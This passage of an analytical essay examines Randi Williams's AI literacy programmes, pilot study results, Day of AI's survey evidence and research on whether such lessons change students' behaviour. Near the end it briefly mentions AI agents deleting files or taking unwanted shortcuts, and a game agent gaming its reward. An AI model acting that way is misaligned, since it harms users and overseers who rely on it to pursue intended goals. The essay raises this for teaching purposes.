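Williams analyzes AI using design justice, which judges a design by asking who participated, who benefited and who was harmed. She adapted the activity from Blakeley Payne, a former Media Lab student, who applied the questions to the Apple Watch's blood oxygen app in the Tang Institute's *What makes a piece of technology ethical?*. The app could spare people with weak immune systems a risky trip to the doctor. But the watch cost $400 and needed an iPhone, and blood oximeters overestimate oxygen levels about three times as often in Black people as in white people, so the app was less likely to benefit patients who were poor or Black.

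Williams's students practised the questions on classroom rules, then applied them to their own projects. One 13-year-old Black girl, who spoke English and Twi, designed a project that used Jibo to translate between a doctor and a woman who doesn't speak English.

The project starts well on participation, because its designer knew what it is like to live in two languages. But patients, doctors and medical interpreters know things that she didn't. Payne wants people from the affected community to be equal partners in a design, so that nobody has to guess what they need. Students had little chance to arrange that in a five-day online workshop.

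The girl listed as benefits that the doctor could find out what was wrong and the woman could get the care she needed. Williams showed the rest of the girl's analysis in the 2025 keynote. It included another benefit, that nobody would have to bring in translators, and two harms, that people might lose their jobs and that Jibo might not speak the patient's language. Not needing translators would benefit the hospital but could put the translators out of work, and the three questions are meant to help people notice this kind of conflict.

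She missed what may be the most serious harm, which is that Jibo might speak the patient's language but mistranslate, and the patient and doctor might not know. In the next step of design justice, students redesign the system to protect the most vulnerable people. For example, Jibo could translate only until an interpreter arrives, or translate each answer back so that the speaker can check it. Payne adds that sometimes the best choice is to build nothing, but students are unlikely to reach that conclusion in a course that ends with everyone presenting a project.

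### What happened in the AI for Wellbeing pilot

The girl was one of 23 students in a study of AI for Wellbeing, which the team piloted in summer 2023 with a Massachusetts non-profit that serves underrepresented young people. The full course takes 30 hours, but the pilot took ten, spread over five days online. The students were 10 to 15 years old. Thirteen were girls, 13 were Asian American or Pacific Islander, six were Black, and 13 spoke another language at home.

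Williams and colleagues gave them a short test of AI knowledge before and after the workshop. The average score rose from 61% to 71%, but 17 students took the first test and only 11 took the second. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if the workshop had made no difference. The researchers also couldn't match each student's two sets of answers. If weaker students skipped the second test, the average could have risen without anyone learning anything.

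Students improved most on the questions about machine learning (32% to 64%) and chatbots (37% to 60%). Williams and her colleagues wrote that students had little room to improve on the other two questions. That is reasonable for the question on benefits and harms, where students began at 74%, but not for the one on the definition of AI, where they began at 58%.

The only significant gains were in students' ratings of their own ability to use AI for social good, analyze its ethical consequences and present it to others. The median rating for each rose from 2 to 3. The projects were more mixed. All 11 students who submitted code had a working program, though five of the programs closely resembled the examples the team provided. Of the 17 who submitted the ethics worksheet, only ten filled in the part on good and bad effects, and eight of those identified a relevant harm.

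The results for underrepresented students matter most to Williams's argument. The researchers counted students as underrepresented in technology if they were female, Black or biracial. This included all 13 girls, so the category covered more than half the class and grouped Asian American girls with Black boys. No student identified as Hispanic or Native American, though the researchers name both groups as underrepresented in the AI workforce.

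Before the workshop, half of the underrepresented students agreed that they belonged in AI, compared with all but one of the others. Afterwards, all but two of the underrepresented students agreed. But only one of them said they could rely on their AI skills, up from none before the workshop, when all the other students had said so. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and at most 11 students answered the second time.

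The course was meant to build both belonging and confidence, yet these students felt they belonged but lacked confidence in their AI skills. Ten hours may have been too few, and teachers asked for more hands-on time. Still, the students had volunteered, with their parents' support, and nearly all the participants said they could already program. If even they doubted their AI skills, Williams is probably right that offering a course isn't enough, though the pilot doesn't show that her methods remove the doubt.

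### Should a school teach activism?

Impact.AI openly aims for students to form "activist identities". A parent or school board could object that this is political, and that a public school should not recruit children to one side when they have to attend and their families disagree about what a fair society looks like. The vocabulary of design justice makes this worry more concrete. Payne writes of a "matrix of domination", in which racism, class and other forms of oppression reinforce one another, and hopes students will think of technology in terms of justice and liberation. Many families would see that as a political position.

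Williams argues partly on civic grounds, since she wants the people AI affects to help shape it. She and her colleagues also argue that the usual way of teaching computing isn't neutral, because society's exclusion of women and minorities carries over into the classroom and a teacher who ignores it helps continue it. On this view, students who have learned that technology belongs to other people need more than technical facts to unlearn that belief.

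The civic argument justifies teaching students how to influence technology, much as schools already teach them how to vote or write to a representative. It doesn't justify telling them which changes to want. The three design justice questions are mostly acceptable by that standard, since people of any politics can ask who gained and who lost from a design. The instruction to protect the most vulnerable first is more open to dispute. A fair test would be whether a student can earn full marks for arguing carefully that Jibo should replace interpreters because more patients would then get help. If she can, the course is teaching her to take part in politics without choosing her side.

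The students' 2023 projects were hardly partisan. Eight of the 20 were medical, many of them versions of Baymax, the health robot from the film *Big Hero 6*, and six were about mental health.

### Would a more varied workforce build fairer AI?

Williams and her colleagues write that researchers often link AI's harms to the shortage of women and of Black, Hispanic and Native American people in the AI workforce. On AI for Kids, Williams illustrated the idea with seat belts, which male engineers designed without women and children in mind, and with early smart speakers that had trouble with women's voices.

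But in the smart-speaker story, the problem is whose voices the companies used for testing, and Williams's remedy is to collect a wider range of voices. The gender of a team's members doesn't determine whether they do this, so hiring a more varied team makes the speaker fairer only if it changes the data or the tests.

Newer speech systems don't consistently work better for men, either. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review, notes that some studies have found more errors for women, which researchers often blame on a lack of female speech in the training data. But *AHELM* (2025), a benchmark of AI models that process audio, found no significant difference between the sexes in most cases, though several of Google's Gemini models did better with men on one dataset. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found almost no gap on one set of recordings, but on another,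 Fair-Speech, recent models made 1.5 to 2.4 times as many errors with men as with women. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) cautions that the Fair-Speech gap is much larger than comparable studies have found, so the dataset may exaggerate it.

Williams was describing the first smart speakers, so none of this proves her wrong about them. She also said the devices still struggle with children and some accents, and the 2025 review agrees. But most engineers are men, so their gender doesn't easily explain systems that misunderstand men more often.

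In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues directly tested the link between programmers and bias in their programs. They asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores from biographical details. Some engineers, chosen at random, received representative training data, while the rest received data with realistic gaps. The researchers compared the predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people.

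Bias came mostly from the data. The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, but engineers of the same sex tended to make similar errors, which gives mixed teams an advantage. For example, if someone's true score is 250 and two men's programs both predict 270, their average is still 270. If a woman's program predicts 240, averaging it with one of the men's gives 255. The experiment therefore supports mixed teams, but not expecting a woman or a minority engineer to write fairer software alone.

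The experiment is a limited test of Williams's claim. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. They all had the same narrow task, and none could decide what to build or try the product on themselves. Buolamwini found the fault in face detection because she experienced it herself, and an experiment that uses a table of survey data does not allow for that kind of discovery.

Interviews with working developers come closer to it. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, spoke to 25 people on four AI projects at one software company. The interviewees said colleagues from different backgrounds had helped them question assumptions and spot bias in data, but the researchers did not measure whether the finished systems were fairer. The interviews were not anonymous, and nobody reported the friction that other studies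 have found in diverse teams, so people may have been saying what sounded right. Developers in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also saw a uniform team as a warning sign of bias, but they stressed that diversity includes professional and life experience as well as demographics.

Williams has a simpler argument for opening up the workforce that doesn't depend on this evidence. In the 2021 interview study, she and her colleagues warned that people without skills in emerging technologies may be unable to compete for the highest-paying jobs. If so, girls and Black students deserve a fair chance at those jobs even if the software they write is no fairer than anyone else's.

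## Can school lessons do what she asks of them?

The three studies of Williams's lessons described so far involved 181 children, and researchers were on hand throughout. Most schools will never get that help, so Day of AI is meant to work without it. Teachers download its free lessons and teach them on their own.

### Day of AI's lessons and reach

MIT RAISE started Day of AI in 2021 and spun it off as a non-profit in August 2024. Despite the name, teachers can use the lessons on any day. Day of AI's *Impact Report 2024* describes modules of four to eight hours for students aged 4 to 18, split into blocks of 30 to 45 minutes and designed for teachers with little or no background in technology.

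In *Establishing AI Literacy before Adopting AI*, Hollands and Breazeal (2024) describe a favourite activity called "AI or Not". The teacher shows slides of things like a toaster, a face filter and a self-driving car, and students use five questions to decide which are artificially intelligent. In another unit, students train an image classifier and design something with it. One boy in North Carolina trained his on photos of underripe, ripe and overripe apples to help colour-blind people choose fruit.

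Williams has contributed research and, increasingly, teacher training. In June 2025 she and Jeffrey Riley, Day of AI's executive director, addressed Alabama's school superintendents as part of a year of visits to US states that Day of AI (2025) called an ambitious campaign. According to MIT RAISE's *2025 Impact Report* (2025), she and two colleagues also ran 15 workshops in seven Colombian cities, and she led a four-day course in Rwanda for more than 150 people who train teachers. The Colombian teachers rated their readiness to teach AI at 2.67 out of 5 before the programme and 3.95 after it. More than half had since introduced AI topics to their students.

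That September, Day of AI and MIT RAISE (2025) launched a national campaign, Responsible AI for America's Youth. It offered teachers free online workshops up to 20 times a week and ended with a student festival in Boston in July 2026.

MIT RAISE says Day of AI's lessons have reached more than two million students in 175 countries. Such totals are very rough. MIT RAISE's *2023 Impact Report* (2023) put that year's reach at over 500,000 students, based on what people entered when they registered. About 7,500 people had registered, or about 67 students each. The 190 teachers who later told evaluators they had taught the lessons averaged 63 students each. The estimate is therefore about right only if nearly everyone who registered taught the lessons, but about a third of them weren't teachers.

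### What the teachers reported

In her 2025 keynote, Williams reported that teachers' average rating of their own AI knowledge had risen from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 10, and their optimism about AI from 5.6 to 7.1. The figures match a survey about the 2022–23 school year, so they were already about two years old. Of the 7,500 people who had registered, 265 answered the survey, and those who liked the lessons were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also seem to have given their before and after ratings in a single questionnaire, so the "before" scores depend on memory.

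Williams also showed a slide headed "Student Outcomes", with 79% for understanding how AI works and 60% for understanding its implications. The slide gave no sample size, and the question above the figures was how much Day of AI had helped "your students", so these were teachers' opinions. The 2024 impact reports from MIT RAISE and Day of AI count students but give no results for what they learned. The 2023 report does give ratings, again from teachers, on a scale of 0 to 10:

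| Unit | Teachers who answered | Students' knowledge before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Can AI Do? | 55 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT in School | 32 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Intro to Voice AI | 26 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Teachable Machines | 21 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Can Machines Be Creative? | 15 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

A teacher who has spent hours preparing and teaching a unit has every reason to think that students learned from it. A rating of 4.6 also doesn't measure whether a student can predict what a classifier will do with an unfamiliar example, which even the small PopBots test could measure. MIT RAISE acknowledged this in 2023, calling its study "purely descriptive and self-reported" and suggesting tests before and after the lessons. Two years later, Day of AI surveyed 433 educators and interviewed ten, then reported "significant improvements in student learning", which a survey of teachers can't establish.

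In the 2022–23 survey, over 70% of the teachers told Hollands and Breazeal that the lessons had helped students at least to some extent with how AI works, where people use it and how it can benefit society. The share was between 50% and 65% for bias, privacy, equity and the dangers of AI. This comparison is the most useful result, because general enthusiasm for the lessons would raise every rating. By the teachers' account, the lessons helped less with the topics that distinguish Williams's approach. This could be because the ethics is harder, or because teachers who were short of time often cut material, sometimes to avoid difficult content.

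### Is more optimism a success?

Williams asks people to embrace AI's possibilities while admitting its limits. By that standard, the rise in optimism that Day of AI's evaluators treated as good news could equally be bad news, since someone who has just learned how a biased dataset makes a face detector fail might reasonably become less optimistic. Hollands and Breazeal reported that the lessons' focus on ethical use had helped to ease teachers' concerns about misuse, which is worrying if misuse is as likely as before.

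People can be optimistic about AI's effect on society without trusting a particular answer, though. A teacher can hope for better medicines from AI while checking everything a chatbot writes. Some people may also have started out too frightened. Because respondents gave only a single score, the survey can't distinguish a well-informed optimist from someone who enjoyed the lesson.

At Day of AI's 2025 celebration in Boston, while others presented AI-generated self-portraits, one student had decided not to use generative AI at all because of the energy and water that data centres consume. That student is what Williams means by a conscious consumer, yet might well count as a failure on an optimism scale.

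The programme's commercial partners make this more awkward. Amazon's education programme helped organise a student workshop for the 2023 Day of AI, and one of the high school units teaches students to program Alexa, whose hold on young children worries Williams. These links are a good reason not to use optimism about AI as a measure of success, though they don't show that Amazon influenced the lessons.

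### Whose job is it to make AI safe?

Hollands and Breazeal describe students in Ohio who were spooked by My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had added to its app. When one of them took a picture in a classroom, the chatbot asked what was on the wall and remarked that she seemed to be with friends. The students were angry that they couldn't remove it. Their teacher turned to Day of AI to help them feel less powerless. A lesson could explain the chatbot, but only Snapchat's owner could add a way to turn it off.

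Data & Society, a US research institute, makes a general objection of this kind in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026). It compares AI literacy to media literacy, which in its view placed the blame on social media users for disinformation that platforms had helped to spread. It draws on *(404) Job Not Found*, Akanegbu's (2026) study of how Atlanta prepares its workers for AI. Akanegbu argues that companies and officials keep the meaning of AI literacy vague, so that a mostly Black workforce takes the blame for being out of work. She says literacy "puts the onus on the workers to adapt".

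Akanegbu wrote about adults and jobs, so her findings count most against the jobs argument that Williams borrowed from Brynjolfsson. But the objection is arguably stronger for children, because a five-year-old did not choose the speaker in the kitchen and can't read its privacy policy. In the TED talk, according to Recall, Williams warned that many smart toys are designed to be addictive and expose children to manipulation and security breaches. Yet her advice was mostly for parents, whom she told to question the machine's answers with their children. She also said she wanted a generation that knows it can rewrite the rules governing AI, but a child who can rewrite a PopBot's rules still can't rewrite Alexa's, because only Amazon can do that.

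Her best reply is that her definition of literacy includes making demands on companies. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Building Racial Justice in AI*, she was a program manager at the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that makes such demands. Her aim of educating informed advocates is close to Data & Society's proposed "AI Civics", which would teach people to use tools such as collective bargaining, local permits and school purchasing rules. Some of Day of AI's lessons already do part of this. One unit for ages 8 to 10 covers rights to privacy, safety and freedom from discrimination, and students spent an average of 8.5 hours on it, longer than on any other unit.

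At the July 2026 festival, 98 high school students from all 50 states met as a mock Senate and passed a set of rules for AI in schools by 82 votes to 16, according to AASA's *Students from All 50 States Approve AI Policy Recommendations* (2026). Day of AI's *The STUDENT FIRST Act* (2026) lists rights and responsibilities for students, parents, teachers and administrators. The festival gave students real practice in advocacy, which Williams's own AI for Wellbeing pilot did not. But school leaders had picked the students, as NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* (2026) reported, and the vote was not binding. An ordinary class that spends four hours on Day of AI gets no comparable practice.

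So the reply works only if the lessons actually cover companies and laws, and if nobody offers them as a substitute for regulation. Federal policy gives little reassurance about the second condition. Congress had passed no AI rules for schools when the students met. In the passage that Data & Society quotes, President Trump's executive order on AI education calls for young people to learn to use and create AI so that the United States "remains a global leader". That covers the building part of Williams's programme but not her emphasis on ethics and equity. Day of AI has made a similar case. Its Alabama presentation covered ethical guidelines, but also preparing the future workforce and making the country a leader in educational technology. Williams talked about equity in her own statement that day.

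### Which lessons will last?

AI changes faster than schools do. Pattie Morales, who develops AI lessons for the Indian Community School in Wisconsin, wrote in November 2026 that schools often write policies for tools that will have changed by the time anyone approves the policies. By that month, AI agents could carry out long tasks using software and websites without a person approving each step. Most of the lessons in Williams's studies, though, are about programs that sort an example or give one reply and then stop.

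The lessons on training data have aged well, because gaps in the data still cause failures. In *Finding Our Way Forward*, Morales describes second graders who sort buttons by size, colour or shape and look for ambiguous ones that a machine might misclassify, which is much the same idea as the food lesson in PopBots. Questions about who benefits have aged even better, because they don't depend on the technology. Morales's older students investigate data centres in Wisconsin, asking who profits, who suffers the environmental harm and whether Native Nations had a say. Williams's design justice questions would work just as well there.

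Other lessons need replacing. Day of AI's unit on machine creativity taught generative adversarial networks, but most image generators now work differently. Teaching students to spot deepfakes by eye barely worked in the 2020 workshops and has become less useful as the fakes improve. Students would do better to learn how to check where a video came from. The keynote's sentence-completion exercise still shows how a chatbot produces text, but it doesn't explain why an AI agent might delete a file or take a shortcut that nobody wanted.

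For that, students need to know about goals and rewards, which has made an older Day of AI unit, Game AI, more relevant. It compares programs that follow fixed rules with programs that learn by trial and reward, called reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train agents. A class could reward a simple game character for collecting coins and watch it keep collecting them instead of heading for the finish line. Students could then ask what an agent may do without permission, who can stop it and who is responsible if it makes a mistake.

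One of Williams's own messages also needs qualifying. According to Recall, she told the TED audience that AI systems are made of rules established by people, and suggested that parents ask who created the rules behind an answer. This is true of the PopBot that plays rock-paper-scissors, but nobody wrote a rule that nurses are women, as her own lesson on word analogies shows. People are still responsible because they chose the data and the rewards, but a child who looks for the person who wrote the rule may not find anyone.

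Revising the lessons is feasible. Day of AI Australia's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) promises a revision every year, and the US team has since added lessons on chatbots and on AI in the arts. Keeping teachers up to date is harder. They spent an average of four hours preparing to teach the 2022–23 lessons, and a teacher who has already translated or adapted a unit has to start again when a new version comes out.

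### Does understanding change what students do?

Many children use AI without understanding how it works. One in three US children under eight used AI for learning, according to Common Sense Media research reported in the Redmond Spokesman's *National AI Literacy Day Mobilizes Thousands Nationwide* (2025). In Taiwan, a survey by Day of AI's local partner found that over 90% of students and teachers had used AI tools, but fewer than a quarter of students felt confident that they understood how AI works. Williams's argument depends on the assumption that children would use AI more carefully if they understood it better.

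The most relevant test comes from a French middle school. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave some classes a two-hour workshop on how chatbots generate text and why they make mistakes, with practice in judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended, all aged about 13 to 15, solved six science problems with a chatbot's help.

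Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the students this. Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the faulty prompts, while the other group accepted 66.7%. When workshop students accepted a faulty prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

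This is better evidence than any of the Day of AI surveys, because the researchers recorded what students decided to do. But the two groups may have differed from the start, since the school's timetable determined which classes attended and 27 students who took the workshop missed the test. The workshop also combined explanation with practice, so students might have behaved the same way after the practice alone, without learning how a chatbot generates text. That result would be compatible with Williams's lessons, which have always had students try things out, but it would weaken her claim that they need to know how AI works.

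Clerc and colleagues also asked students how much they trusted ChatGPT, how useful they found it and whether they knew its limits. The answers had almost no relationship to how well students did on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The questionnaire was not a validated test, but the weak relationship is one more reason to doubt that Day of AI's ratings are a good guide to how students use AI.

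Other research is less encouraging. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru which found, according to its title, that a short AI literacy course "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". A lesson can also make students too suspicious. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT, students got an answer wrong 46 times after ignoring a correct suggestion, but only 14 times by following the chatbot. In the French study, too, students without the workshop did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own. A lesson that dwells on AI's failures may therefore teach children only to doubt chatbots, when they also need to learn when to trust them.

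All of this research concerns schoolwork. Williams worries at least as much about children's affection for AI. In the TED talk, she described a kindergartner who already considered her family's voice assistant a best friend. Clerc and colleagues deliberately left out two skills that matter most for such a child as she grows up: noticing when a chatbot is flattering her and deciding when not to use one.
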